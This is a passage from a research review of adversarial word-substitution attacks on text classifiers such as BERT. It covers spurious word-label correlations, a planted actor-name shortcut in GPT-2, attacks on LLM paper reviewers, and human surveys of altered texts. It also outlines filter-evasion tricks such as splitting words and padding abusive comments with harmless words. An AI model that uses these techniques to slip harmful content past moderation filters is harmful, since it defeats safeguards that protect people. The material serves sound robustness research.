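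A linear classifier adds up a fixed weight for each word. After training on about 1,700 original reviews, one such classifier was right on 80.0% of other originals but only 51.0% of revised ones, about what random guessing would achieve. The words it weighted as positive included "romantic", "will" and "my", and the negative ones included "horror", "minutes" and "script". Training on the original and revised reviews together removed these associations, because each irrelevant word now appeared in both a positive and a negative version of the same review.

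Irrelevant words don't explain the whole drop in accuracy, though. A classifier that adds up word weights will still count "fantastic" as praise in "supposed to be fantastic", so it can also fail by misreading the edit itself. Kaushik and colleagues isolated the effect of the irrelevant words by cutting the edited passages out of the training reviews and training classifiers on what was left. The linear classifier then scored 57.8% on intact reviews, so the remaining words did carry a weak signal. BERT scored 49.2%, meaning it learned nothing useful from them. BERT's accuracy had also dropped much less than the linear classifier's on the revised reviews, to 82.2% from 87.4% on the originals.

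BERT's accuracy dropped far more on sentence pairs. Even after BERT was trained on 500,000 pairs from SNLI, its accuracy fell from 90.4% on the original pairs to 54.3% on pairs whose first sentence workers had rewritten to change the label.

### Whether the classifier uses the correlation

A word can predict a label in the training data without affecting the classifier. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) tests separately whether a pattern predicts a label and whether it affects the classifier. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as the presence of "never", as small tests that a program can run. The researchers use statistical checks to keep the patterns that predict a label. A language model then rewrites texts to remove each pattern while keeping the meaning, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's confidence falls.

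On MNLI, another textual entailment dataset, ten patterns reached the final list. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT, used six. On two sets of movie reviews, the same procedure found no pattern that the classifiers used.

That result matters here because researchers often test word-substitution attacks on movie reviews. It is consistent with BERT's small loss of accuracy on Kaushik and colleagues' revised reviews, and it suggests that simple word-label correlations aren't the main reason such attacks succeed on sentiment. It doesn't rule them out, because the search covers only patterns that a language model proposed, and a second language model, not a person, judged whether the rewriting had kept the meaning. A classifier might also depend on "film" in one review without following any general rule about the word.

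In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) planted a correlation in the training data so that they knew what the classifier could have learned. They inserted one actor's name into some of the positive movie reviews and another's into some of the negative ones, then trained GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, to classify the reviews. The names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews.

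| Test reviews | Original actor | Actor planted in positive reviews | Actor planted in negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% correct | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% correct | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Readers don't treat an actor's name as praise, but changing the name made the classifier misclassify two-thirds of negative reviews. When the names appeared in 1% of the training data, it misclassified every review that contained the "wrong" actor. Eshuijs and colleagues traced much of the effect to a few attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one word position to another. These heads detected the name and pushed the output towards a label before the network had processed the whole review. The experiment shows that a small amount of data can create a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how many shortcuts this strong occur naturally.

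Training methods can suppress some of these words. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, tested a method that looks for relationships that hold across several sources of data. It reliably rejected planted shortcuts, but needed careful tuning to handle features with a real meaning. "Romantic" is presumably harder to handle than a planted name, since it can express an opinion as well as describe a genre.

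### Features that predict well but mean nothing to people

A classifier may also use patterns that nobody would think to name. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued this for images. In the paper, a feature f is any function that turns an input x into a number, and the correct label y is +1 or −1. The feature is useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, and robust if the average stays positive after an adversary makes the most damaging change allowed to each input. A dog's ears would be robust, while a faint texture common in pictures of dogs could be useful without being robust. Training a classifier only for accuracy does not favor the ears over the texture.

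To test the idea, they took a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes and altered each one, almost invisibly, until a classifier assigned it to a randomly chosen class. They then labeled it as that class. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. But a new classifier trained only on these photographs was right about 63.3% of normal ones, where guessing would give 10%. In a harder version, all the photographs in each class got the same wrong label, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy was still 43.7%. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes.

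Ilyas and colleagues don't claim that all adversarial examples arise this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for those that exploit a blind spot in one particular trained network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes how alien the features are, and proposes that many of them are small parts of things people recognize, such as a cat's whiskers. Text may have an equivalent in the example by Liang and colleagues, where PivotAttack picked out "hard" from the phrase "hard to resist".

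The evidence from text is much thinner. *Improving the Adversarial Robustness of NLP Models by Information Bottleneck* (2022) added a layer after BERT that restricts how much information passes through, on the assumption that non-robust features would be lost first. On texts altered by TextFooler, accuracy rose from 2.7% to 37.1%, and words that matched the sentence's sentiment gained influence. The layer may have removed features that mean nothing to people, but it could have had a similar effect just by making BERT less sensitive to odd words. *Disentangled Text Representation Learning with Information-Theoretic Perspective for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) has a similar problem. It uses adversarial texts to identify non-robust features, partly because these texts differ from normal ones in word frequency and fluency, so the method may be learning to recognize tampering.

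Repeating the image experiment with text would require human validation. If an attack changes "riveting" to "baffling" in a positive text and the researchers label the result negative, the label is correct, and a new classifier could learn from it in the ordinary way. The experiment would test the idea only if people still read the altered texts as positive.

Ilyas and colleagues also use shared features to explain why an adversarial image made for one classifier often fools another. Jin and colleagues found moderate transfer of this kind with TextFooler, and more in textual entailment than in text classification. But two classifiers trained on the same texts also had few or no examples of the same rare words, which would produce transfer even if the classifiers shared no hidden features.

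### How deletion scores mislead

Sometimes the classifier depends on the odd word less than the word's importance score suggests. Scores for single words can be wrong when two words carry the same evidence. For example, a classifier might label "a funny, hilarious film" as positive with a confidence of 0.95, but need only one of the two compliments to be sure.

| Deleted (invented) | P(positive) that remains | Drop |
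|---|---|---|
| funny | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| hilarious | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| film | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| funny and hilarious | 0.40 | 0.55 |

Deleting one word at a time ranks "film" first, although "funny" and "hilarious" together matter more than five times as much. A reader who marked those two words would appear to rely on different words from the classifier, even though both rely on the same ones. TextFooler ranks the words only once, at the start, so its ranking would not reflect that replacing "funny" had made "hilarious" crucial. This problem is probably worse in long, repetitive reviews than in single sentences.

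Deleting words also produces text unlike anything in the training data. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, showed how badly classifiers can behave on such text. Their procedure, input reduction, uses the same importance formula as TextFooler but removes the least important word, recomputes the scores, and repeats for as long as the prediction stays the same. The remaining words should be the ones that matter most.

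Models often don't need the words that people rely on. One model had to answer "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" from a paragraph about Nikola Tesla. When Feng and colleagues reduced the question to the single word "did", the model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. Across the reading questions, this kind of reduction left an average of 2.3 words.

Feng and colleagues then gave original and reduced inputs to crowd workers. On the reading questions, workers scored 81 out of 100 with the original inputs and 32 with the reduced ones. On entailment, their accuracy fell from 76% to 28% when the second sentence followed from the first, but hardly changed for neutral pairs. Workers on these two tasks split almost evenly when asked to choose between the reduced inputs and inputs with words deleted at random.

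This doesn't mean that the model based its original answer on "did". Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since ordinary training never teaches a model to be unsure about fragments. In "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?", the team's name had the lowest importance score. Removing it made the question unanswerable, because the paragraph also covered the other team, but the model's confidence barely changed. The scores were also unstable. In another question, removing a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important.

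Training the models further to be unsure about reduced inputs made those inputs less nonsensical. The Tesla question was now cut only to "spend Astor money on ?", and workers' score on the reduced reading questions rose to 52. The models lost no accuracy on ordinary questions. So at least some of the nonsense came from a flaw in the models' confidence that training could correct.

An attack that deletes one word from an intact review changes the text less than input reduction does. Feng and colleagues note that one-word deletion usually picks out words that people find reasonable. But even one deletion can leave a broken phrase such as "a warm and funny".

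### Rare replacements

The word an attack inserts may matter as much as the word it removes. Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020) found in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples* that attacks consistently replace common words with rarer ones. In one case, changing "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy" switched RoBERTa's prediction from positive to negative. Mozes, Kleinberg and Griffin (2022) showed in *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* that the difference in frequency between the original word and its replacement is smaller when people choose the replacements.

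Their defense replaces rare words with similar, more common ones before classifying the text. On IMDb reviews altered by the attack PWWS, this raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 41.0% to 75.4%. The improvement is weaker evidence about rarity than it seems, because changing "odoriferous" back to "sweet" removes a rare word but also undoes the attack. Their comparison of four attacks on RoBERTa, which had an accuracy of 93.4% on IMDb before any attack, is better evidence.

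| Attack | Word to replace | Replacement | How many times rarer, roughly | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | Random synonym | 67 | 87.3% |
| Prioritized | Random | Synonym that lowers confidence most | 55 | 41.5% |
| PWWS | Chosen by effect on the classifier | Synonym that lowers confidence most | 12 | 41.0% |
| Genetic | Evolutionary search | Evolutionary search | 16 | 47.7% |

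The random attack introduced the rarest words but did the least damage, so rarity alone isn't enough to fool the classifier. The prioritized attack picked words to replace at random but chose the most harmful synonym for each, and it did as much damage as PWWS. On these long reviews, the choice of replacement seems to have mattered much more than the choice of word to replace, though the attacks may differ in how many words they changed. On single-sentence reviews, the prioritized attack left accuracy at 68.9%, compared with 57.4% for PWWS, so the choice of word to replace matters more in short texts.

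Mozes and colleagues allowed only replacements as common as the original word, and the attacks became much weaker. But this restriction also left far fewer candidate words, so the result doesn't establish whether the unrestricted attacks worked because their replacements were rare.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, counted how often each word appeared in the training data. On Yelp reviews, the median count was 4,240 for the words that TextFooler replaced and 19 for the replacements. BERT-Attack was an exception, with medians of 4,521 for the replaced words and 3,398 for the replacements. Its replacements seem to work because they are familiar words that BERT associates with the other label, since about 64% of them were relatively more common in the opposite class. For TextFooler the figure was 55%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

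Hauser and colleagues then tried training BERT on similar replacements. For each batch of training texts, they used gradients to find the most important words, replaced up to 40% of the text with loosely related words, and kept the original labels. They chose replacements using the same kind of word vectors that TextFooler uses, favoring the less similar candidates.

| Dataset | TextFooler's success before | After | BERT's normal accuracy before | After |
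|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews | 90.47% | 29.79% | 97.31% | 97.10% |
| AG News topics | 84.99% | 52.37% | 94.57% | 94.82% |

They conclude that many attacks succeed by giving the classifier text unlike what it was trained on. The drop on Yelp is large and came with almost no loss of accuracy, so it seems unlikely that BERT was deeply unable to handle these words. But besides making rare words familiar, the training taught BERT to rely less on any single important word, because it scrambled those words and kept the label. It may even have taught BERT to ignore real changes in meaning, since people rated such replacements poorly.

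Familiarity also can't be the full explanation. TextFooler still succeeded on half of the news texts. When Hauser and colleagues trained BERT on about 179,000 of TextFooler's adversarial reviews, TextFooler's success rate on Yelp rose to 95.12%. They suspect that these reviews made poor training material because many differed from the originals by only a word or two.

### The lost word and the new word

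Replacing a word takes away the old one and adds a new one, and either step can change the prediction. If w is the original word and w′ the replacement, the total fall in confidence splits into two parts:

total fall = [P(text) − P(text without w)] + [P(text without w) − P(text with w′)]

The first bracket is the importance score, and the second measures how the classifier responds to the replacement. Two swaps in "a warm and funny film" show the difference. The figures for the replacements are invented.

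| Swap | Original | Word deleted | Word replaced | Fall from losing the old word | Fall from adding the new word |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| film → flick | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| warm → thermic | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.33 |

In the first swap, the classifier depended on "film", a word that readers pass over, and adding "flick" in its place restored a little of the lost confidence. In the second, removing "warm" lowered the classifier's confidence only slightly, but adding "thermic" lowered it much more. Asking people whether the replaced word is relevant would reveal the first fault but not the second, because "warm" is a sensible word to rely on. The remedies differ too, since better-balanced training data might cure the dependence on "film" without teaching the classifier what "thermic" means.

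The split has the same weaknesses as deletion scores, because it relies on the classifier's confidence in a text with a word missing. Tuck and Verma offer some independent evidence that classifiers react unusually to altered texts. They masked words one at a time in normal and adversarial texts and measured how far the classifier's internal representation of the text moved. It moved 1.93 times as far in adversarial texts as in normal ones when they masked the words with the largest gradients, and 1.88 times as far when they masked words at random. The instability therefore doesn't seem to be confined to the words that most affect the prediction. However, they masked 20 words per text, which can be nearly half of a short news item, so the random and the important words must often have been the same.

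### When a mismatch is not a fault

Ilyas and colleagues argue that the problem arises partly from how people expect a classifier to work. Training rewards a classifier for correct predictions, not for reaching them as a person would, so it can be expected to use any pattern that helps. Gardner and colleagues want models to understand language, but they concede that correlations between words and labels are useful to anyone who only wants accurate labels.

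The definition of a competency problem also counts against using human rationales as a standard. Most people would mark "amazing" as a reason to call a review positive, but in a competency problem the word by itself proves nothing. A classifier that ignored "amazing" and judged the review from the whole sentence would be better than one that matched the reader's marks.

People may also misjudge which words influenced them. When Kaushik and colleagues had two workers reverse the sentiment of the same review, the places they edited overlapped by only 25.5% on average, and by 16.2% in the longest reviews. This is partly because a review can be reversed in many ways, and two people who edit it differently might still agree on what makes it positive. Still, one person's choice of words is an unreliable benchmark. "Film" and "movie" were among the words that workers removed most often, probably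 because they rewrote whole phrases. Mozes and colleagues (2022) cite a finding that people tend to overestimate the importance of words with strong sentiment. If so, they may also undervalue words with weaker sentiment that influenced their judgment.

A person who saw only half of a review might reasonably guess from the word "horror" that it was negative, if most horror reviews on the site were. They would change their mind after reading the plain praise in the other half. GPT-2's input included the whole passage, but an actor's name still affected its classification more than the rest of what the reviewer had written.

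## Surveys that show readers whole altered texts

We can find out directly whether people still read the altered review as praise by showing them the whole text and asking. Knowing why a classifier relied on "film" doesn't tell us this. Researchers who build attacks often run small surveys of this kind, while Morris and colleagues and Dyrmishi and colleagues ran larger ones on attacks that other people had built.

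### What attack papers ask

Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed 15 papers that introduced attacks and noted how many people had judged the altered texts. Three teams had used no human judges, and two had used them without making clear how many. Eight of the remaining ten had used between two and six. All 12 teams that used judges checked whether people still gave the text its original label, but only three asked whether the text looked altered.

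The count is a little rough. It includes three participants for *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (2019), which introduced an attack called PSO, but three is the number of workers who judged each text, so the total may have been higher. Even so, the evidence that a typical attack preserves the label comes from only a few people.

In the TextFooler study, two university-educated native English speakers served as judges after passing a trial batch. They judged 100 film reviews altered to fool an LSTM and 100 sentence pairs from the entailment dataset SNLI altered to fool BERT. When the judges labeled a shuffled mix of altered and original texts, their labels for the two versions agreed on 92% of the reviews and 85% of the sentence pairs. On a grammar scale from 1 to 5, the altered reviews averaged 4.01 and the originals 4.22. The judges also rated each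 altered text's meaning as similar to the original (1), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0). These ratings averaged 0.91 for reviews and 0.86 for sentence pairs.

These scores are high, but an average of 0.91 could mean that 9% of the reviews no longer resembled the originals, or that 18% were ambiguous and the rest were similar. With 100 texts, the 92% figure also has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The judges never had to decide whether a text looked altered.

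In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018) asked 20 volunteers to judge film reviews altered by their genetic attack. The volunteers labeled the sentiment of 100 altered reviews, and 92.3% of their answers matched the original sentiment. They also rated how similar 100 altered reviews were to the originals, on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very different). The average rating was 2.23, only slightly on the similar side of the scale's midpoint of 2.5, though Alzantot and colleagues describe the perceived difference as small.

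An evaluation can also give people an easier task than the classifier had. In *SemAttack*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2022) attacked a classifier that rated Yelp reviews from one to five stars. Annotators chose between only two ratings, the correct one and the wrong one the attack targeted, which was usually at the far end of the scale. They chose correctly for 95.6% of original reviews and 93.9% of altered ones. If an edit had turned a one-star review into a three-star review, most annotators would presumably still have chosen one star, because the only alternative was five.

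Wang and colleagues also had five annotators rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, the language quality of texts from several attacks. Their own attack averaged 3.52, BERT-Attack 3.51 and TextFooler 3.36. The ratings varied by more than a point around each average, so the 0.01-point lead over BERT-Attack is too small to show that their attack produces better text.

Surveys need to ask about similarity and sentiment separately, because changing one word can remove a review's positive sentiment even if the rest stays the same. In *Grey-box Adversarial Attack And Defence For Sentiment Classification* (2021), crowd workers judged 50 successful texts from each of three methods. They found TextFooler's texts the most natural and the most similar to the originals, but a version of the paper's own attack preserved the sentiment better.

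### Attack papers of 2025 and 2026

Newer papers vary just as much in what they ask people. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* relies on an automatic similarity score and the researchers' own reading of some examples. They call their attack's changes "typically more subtle" than those of two rival attacks. But in one example, a review describes a film that uses "some of the figures from the real-life story", meaning people, and the attack replaced "figures" with "numerals". A reader who didn't know which attack had produced the sentence might have judged the change less favorably.

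*LBA* had people classify altered texts from its own attack and four others, and also used GPT-4o as a judge. Liang and colleagues asked their ten students about the words that PivotAttack chose, so their survey doesn't test whether the altered texts kept their labels.

Fazla and colleagues entered their attack in a competition, where outside judges read the altered texts. The attack had done well on the automatic measures, but the judges found that only 7% of its texts preserved the original meaning, while 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. This was the worst result of any team in that round. All the texts came from a fact-checking task, and 96% of them targeted a classifier trained to resist attacks. Both facts probably made preserving the meaning harder, because replacing one name can change a factual claim, and a classifier that withstands mild edits can be fooled only by drastic ones.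 Fazla and colleagues suspect that most of the changes in meaning came from the masked language model that supplied the replacements, and much of the nonsense from deleting words.

Two papers on attacks against large language models also asked people how the text read, but not about its meaning. In *Unveiling the Vulnerability of Graph-LLMs* (2025), three trained students rated texts from 1 to 5 for coherence, fluency and grammar, without knowing which attack had produced them. A well-written text would have scored 5 even if it contradicted the original.

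*Breaking the Reviewer* (2025) tested attacks on language models that review academic papers. People with experience in academic writing tried to pick out the papers that BERT-Attack had altered, and were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Even when they knew a paper had been altered, they found the right paragraph only 8% of the time. The researchers say synonym substitution kept the text natural. The papers' length probably helped hide the changes too, because a few swapped words are easier to miss in a research paper than in a 20-word film review.

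*RedHerring Attack* (2025) describes an attack on programs that detect tampering. Annotators judged whether someone had modified a text to trick a classifier, but they also saw the outputs of the classifier and the detector, so their answers depended partly on how much they trusted the software.

### The ratings by Morris and colleagues

Morris and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to judge TextFooler and the genetic attack. They drew 100 successful adversarial examples for each combination of attack and dataset, and collected ten answers about each example. The workers saw the original and altered texts side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement with the statement "The changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

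TextFooler averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack 2.70, both below the 4 ("agree") that Morris and colleagues had proposed as the minimum for saying that an attack preserves meaning. On average, the workers were unsure about TextFooler and leaned towards disagreement about the genetic attack. TextFooler scored lowest on Yelp reviews, at 3.05, and slightly higher on the two sets of film reviews, at 3.37 and 3.41. The gap between the two attacks' averages is harder to interpret because TextFooler had to fool BERT while the genetic attack had to fool an LSTM.

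The workers often disagreed. On average, 5.09 of the ten chose the most popular answer for a text. If they had picked at random from the five options, that average would have been about 3.8, so there was some consensus, but not a strong one. An average rating near 3 can come from a group split between "agree" and "disagree". With only two judges, as in TextFooler's original evaluation, the result depends a good deal on who they are.

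To test whether altered text made readers suspicious, Morris and colleagues used only one-sentence film reviews, because longer texts take too long to judge. Workers saw a shuffled mix of original and TextFooler-altered sentences and said whether each was real or computer-altered.

| Sentence | Judged real | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 814 | 186 |
| Altered by TextFooler | 430 | 570 |

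The workers were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They leaned towards answering "real". Although they were looking for alterations, they mistook 43% of TextFooler's altered sentences for human writing and wrongly suspected 18.6% of the originals.

### Why "similar" gets kinder answers

The Mechanical Turk workers judged TextFooler much more harshly than the two judges its creators had used. Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to the wording of the question. Mechanical Turk offers a ready-made form for rating two sentences from "Not Similar At All" to "Highly Similar", and many attack papers use similar wording, which leads people to give higher ratings to texts that share most of their words.

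In one of TextFooler's adversarial examples, the attack changed "hardly" to "just" in a review that described "a ho-hum affair, always watchable yet hardly memorable". Seven of the eight words are the same, so a reader could fairly rate the two versions "highly similar". But the reviewer no longer clearly calls the film forgettable, and a person asked whether the change preserves the meaning has to think about that one word.

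The studies used different scales, so the table converts each average to a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).

| Attack | Study | What people judged | Average | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Its creators, film reviews | Similar, ambiguous or dissimilar | 0.91 out of 1 | 0.91 |
| TextFooler | Morris and colleagues, film reviews (one sentence) | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 3.37 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.59 |
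| TextFooler | Dyrmishi and colleagues, three datasets | Whether the altered text preserves the meaning | 2.47 on a scale of 1 to 4 | 0.49 |
| Genetic attack | Alzantot and colleagues | Very similar (1) to very different (4) | 2.23 | 0.59 |
| Genetic attack | Morris and colleagues | Whether the changes preserve the meaning | 2.70 on a scale of 1 to 5 | 0.43 |

The pattern fits the explanation, but the studies differed in more than the wording of their questions. TextFooler's creators used texts made to fool an LSTM, while Morris and colleagues used texts made to fool BERT. Highlighting the differences may also have made the workers stricter by drawing their attention to the one odd word. The volunteers who judged the genetic attack were asked about similarity, yet gave it only 0.59. None of these studies asked the same people both questions about the same texts, which would be a cleaner test.

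*A Geometry-Inspired Attack for Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2020) reports a survey in which workers rated how similar altered texts were to the originals. As a check, some pairs were two copies of the same text. The researchers concluded that long film reviews made it harder for workers to tell whether two texts were identical. The rating for identical copies is therefore a better upper limit for an attack's score than the top of the scale. If identical reviews average 4 out of 5, an attack that also scores 4 has done as well as it could.

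### A survey of 378 readers

Dyrmishi and colleagues ran the largest of the surveys that cover many attacks. They used nine word-substitution attacks against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on IMDB film reviews, one-sentence film reviews and Yelp reviews. The attacks produced 25,283 successful adversarial examples, and the researchers chose 3,168 of them for the survey. No text was longer than 50 words.

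Of the 378 participants, 178 answered advertisements on LinkedIn, university networks and similar channels, and the other 200 came from the crowdsourcing site Prolific. Across both groups, 136 were native or bilingual English speakers, 183 had professional proficiency and 59 had limited proficiency.

The questionnaire had three parts. In the first, each participant saw five altered texts and five unrelated originals in random order, one at a time. They labeled the sentiment as positive or negative, answered questions about grammar and clarity, and chose between "Written by a human" and "Computer-altered". Anyone who chose "Computer-altered" then marked the words they thought had changed. In the second part, participants saw four more altered texts, learned how many words had changed in each, and tried to find them. In the third part, they saw those four texts beside the originals and judged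 whether the attack had added grammar errors and whether it had preserved the meaning.

| Texts | Right label | Judged computer-altered | Meaning preserved (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IGA | 87.5% | 59.1% | 2.58 |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 63.9% | 2.09 |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% | 2.47 |
| FGA | 84.2% | 46.5% | 2.67 |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 65.5% | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1% | 63.9% | 2.07 |
| PSO | 63.5% | 68.5% | 1.99 |
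| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% | 1.70 |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 55.9% | 1.70 |
| All altered texts | 71.86% | 60.33% | 2.11 |
| Originals | 88.78% | 21.43% | |

Participants mislabeled 28.14% of the altered texts and 11.22% of the originals, so the attacks added about 17 percentage points to the error rate. The errors on the originals probably arose because some short reviews are ambiguous or sarcastic and some participants were careless.

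That increase could come about in quite different ways. Suppose that the attacks completely reversed the sentiment of a share f of the texts and left the rest as clear as before. Readers would then mislabel the reversed texts as often as they correctly label originals:

88.78% − f × (88.78% − 11.22%) = 71.86%

This gives an f of about 22%. Now suppose instead that the attacks turned a share g of the texts into gibberish, so that readers had to guess:

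88.78% − g × (88.78% − 50%) = 71.86%

Here g is about 44%. The labels alone can't show whether the substitutions reversed a text's meaning or made it gibberish, because the form had no option for "neutral" or "can't tell". The difference matters because the classifier's new prediction is correct if the meaning was reversed, whereas gibberish has no correct label.

The results also varied widely between attacks. BAE, BERT-Attack and CLARE take their replacements from a masked language model, and participants gave the right label to about 60% of their texts, compared with 79% for the other six attacks. This is as expected, since such replacements fit the sentence but don't necessarily mean the same thing. BAE's texts were among the least suspicious, but people labeled them little better than chance. In an example from *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated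 Adversarial Text*, BAE changed "sorrow" to "humor" and "tears" to "greed" in a list of emotions in a film. The new words are grammatical and ordinary, but they make the film sound quite different.

Readers labeled 85.9% of TextFooler's altered texts correctly, which was not significantly different from the figure for originals. The survey therefore broadly supports its creators' claim that people keep the original label, but it gives much less support to their claim that the meaning stays the same. The contrast is sharper for Kuleshov, named after the researcher who introduced it, with 86.8% of labels right and a meaning score of only 2.09 out of 4. Readers can often tell that an altered review is negative even when they don't agree that it means the same as the original.

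Small differences in the table are unreliable. Each attack's label figure comes from 88 to 233 judgments and has a margin of error of up to about seven points, so the order of the top four could be due to chance.

### How much readers noticed

Participants suspected 60.33% of the altered texts and 21.43% of the originals. The first part contained equal numbers of each, so their accuracy was about 69%. Morris and colleagues found almost exactly the same accuracy with different readers and a single attack, which makes it less likely that either result is a fluke.

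People in both surveys were told to expect altered texts, which probably made them more suspicious than they would be when reading reviews at home. Their suspicion of one in five original texts also suggests this.

Many of the texts were also heavily altered. Dyrmishi and colleagues grouped the texts into bands of five percentage points by the share of words changed, and tried to sample evenly across the bands. More than a quarter of the judgments in the first part were about texts with 35% to 40% of their words replaced, a far larger share than TextFooler usually needs to replace. People suspected texts more often when more words had changed, so the survey probably overstates how often readers would suspect texts from a typical attack. FGA and IGA, two later versions of the genetic attack, change at most 20% of the words, which may help explain why people suspected FGA's texts least often.

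The number of changed words had no clear effect on whether people chose the right label. Many harmless substitutions may leave a short review's sentiment intact, but one badly chosen word can reverse it.

Readers were reasonably good at finding the replaced words. They found 45.28% of them in texts they already suspected, and 52.38% when they knew how many words had changed. In the texts where they knew the number, a little under a quarter of the words had changed on average, so picking words at random would have found roughly 23%.

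People with professional proficiency suspected 64.6% of the altered texts, more than native speakers (57.0%) or people with limited proficiency (54.8%). All three groups gave the right label about equally often, between 70.7% and 72.6% of the time.

Participants suspected 86.8% of the altered texts whose meaning they rated "not clear", but only 25.5% of those they rated "very clear". The same person judged both how clear a text was and whether it was suspicious, so some may have rated a text as unclear because it already seemed artificial.

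### Whether bad grammar makes readers suspicious

Dyrmishi and colleagues found that people were more likely to report grammar errors in texts they thought a human had written than in texts they thought a computer had altered. The researchers conclude that grammar errors do not make a text look less natural. *The Limits of Adversarial Text Attacks*, a later blog post by Dyrmishi, makes the same point less strongly.

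The conclusion rests on a small table, which gives the share of altered texts that participants judged computer-altered for each answer about grammar.

| Answer about grammar | Judged computer-altered |
|---|---|
| Yes | 44.6% |
| No | 73.0% |
| Not sure | 63.6% |

The paper treats "Yes" as meaning that the text contained errors, but the questionnaire item was "Does the text respect grammar rules?" If the table uses the answers as participants gave them, "Yes" means that the grammar was fine, and participants suspected 44.6% of the texts they considered grammatical and 73.0% of those they considered ungrammatical. Bad grammar would then go with more suspicion, as most people would expect.

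Other results in the paper suggest that the answers were switched. In the first part of the survey, where people saw texts alone, the paper reports that BERT-Attack had the lowest rate of grammar errors, at 23.7%, and CLARE the highest, at 53.8%. In the third part, where people compared texts with the originals, BERT-Attack instead had the highest rate of added errors, at 55.4% of texts, and CLARE the lowest, at 16.4%. Across all nine attacks, the correlation between the two sets of figures is −0.91, where −1 would be a perfect reversal.

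The figures imply that the attacks that add the most errors produce the texts with the fewest, which is hard to explain. They would be consistent if the first set were actually the share of texts that people considered grammatical. BERT-Attack would then be the worst in both parts and CLARE the best in both.

Dyrmishi and colleagues report that people found fewer grammar errors in texts with more altered words, although a grammar-checking program found more. They take this as evidence that people and software assess grammar differently, but the same switch in answers would also explain it.

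None of this proves there was a mistake, since the two parts of the survey used different texts. Dyrmishi and colleagues have published the answers, so someone could check. Until someone does, the survey is poor evidence that bad grammar doesn't hurt an attack, and is quite possibly evidence that it does.

### Whether suspicion matters

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that researchers worry too much about whether readers notice the changes. A real attacker wants to get a message past a filter and have people understand it. The target of an insult with a stray space in the middle of a word will notice the space but still understand the insult. Chen and colleagues therefore rank fooling the filter, preserving the harmful meaning and keeping the number of queries low above small edits and fluent writing.

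The argument by Chen and colleagues covers only security research. They accept that small changes and good writing matter more when adversarial texts serve as extra training data, for example.

ROCKET is a simple attack built to imitate real attackers. It inserts spaces into words ("foo lish"), swaps or deletes letters, and adds harmless words that the filter associates with innocent texts. For abusive comments, it is set to add 180 copies of the word "peace" at the end. Any reader would notice the repetition but still see that the comment is unfriendly.

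Chen and colleagues then asked people whether the altered texts kept their harmful meaning. For each attack and each of two tasks, three annotators compared 100 altered texts with the originals. They gave 2 points if the harmful meaning was fully preserved, 1 if it was ambiguous and 0 if it was gone. A vote decided each text's final score.

| Attack | What it changes | Fake reviews (0 to 2) | Abusive comments (0 to 2) |
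|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | Words | 1.71 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | Words | 1.27 | 0.94 |
| PSO | Words | 1.56 | 0.69 |
| BERT-Attack | Words | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, mild setting | Letters | 2.00 | 1.45 |
| DeepWordBug, strong setting | Letters | 2.00 | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | Letters, plus added words | 1.78 | 1.98 |

The scores for fake reviews are difficult to interpret, because readers usually can't tell from the text alone whether a review is fake. The scores for abuse are clearer, and every attack that replaces words lost more than half of the possible points. This is probably because the words that trigger an abuse filter are often the abusive words themselves, so replacing them removes the abuse. Chen and colleagues suspect that very uncommon words also lowered the scores. In one of their examples, PWWS turned a crude joke about a toaster into a sentence about a "wassailer", presumably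 because "toaster" can also mean a person who proposes a toast.

The attack success rate does not measure whether altered texts keep their harmful meaning. BERT-Attack changed the classifier's prediction for 94.6% of the texts in one of the two sets of fake reviews, but its altered fake reviews scored an average of only 0.45 out of 2 for preserving the harmful meaning.

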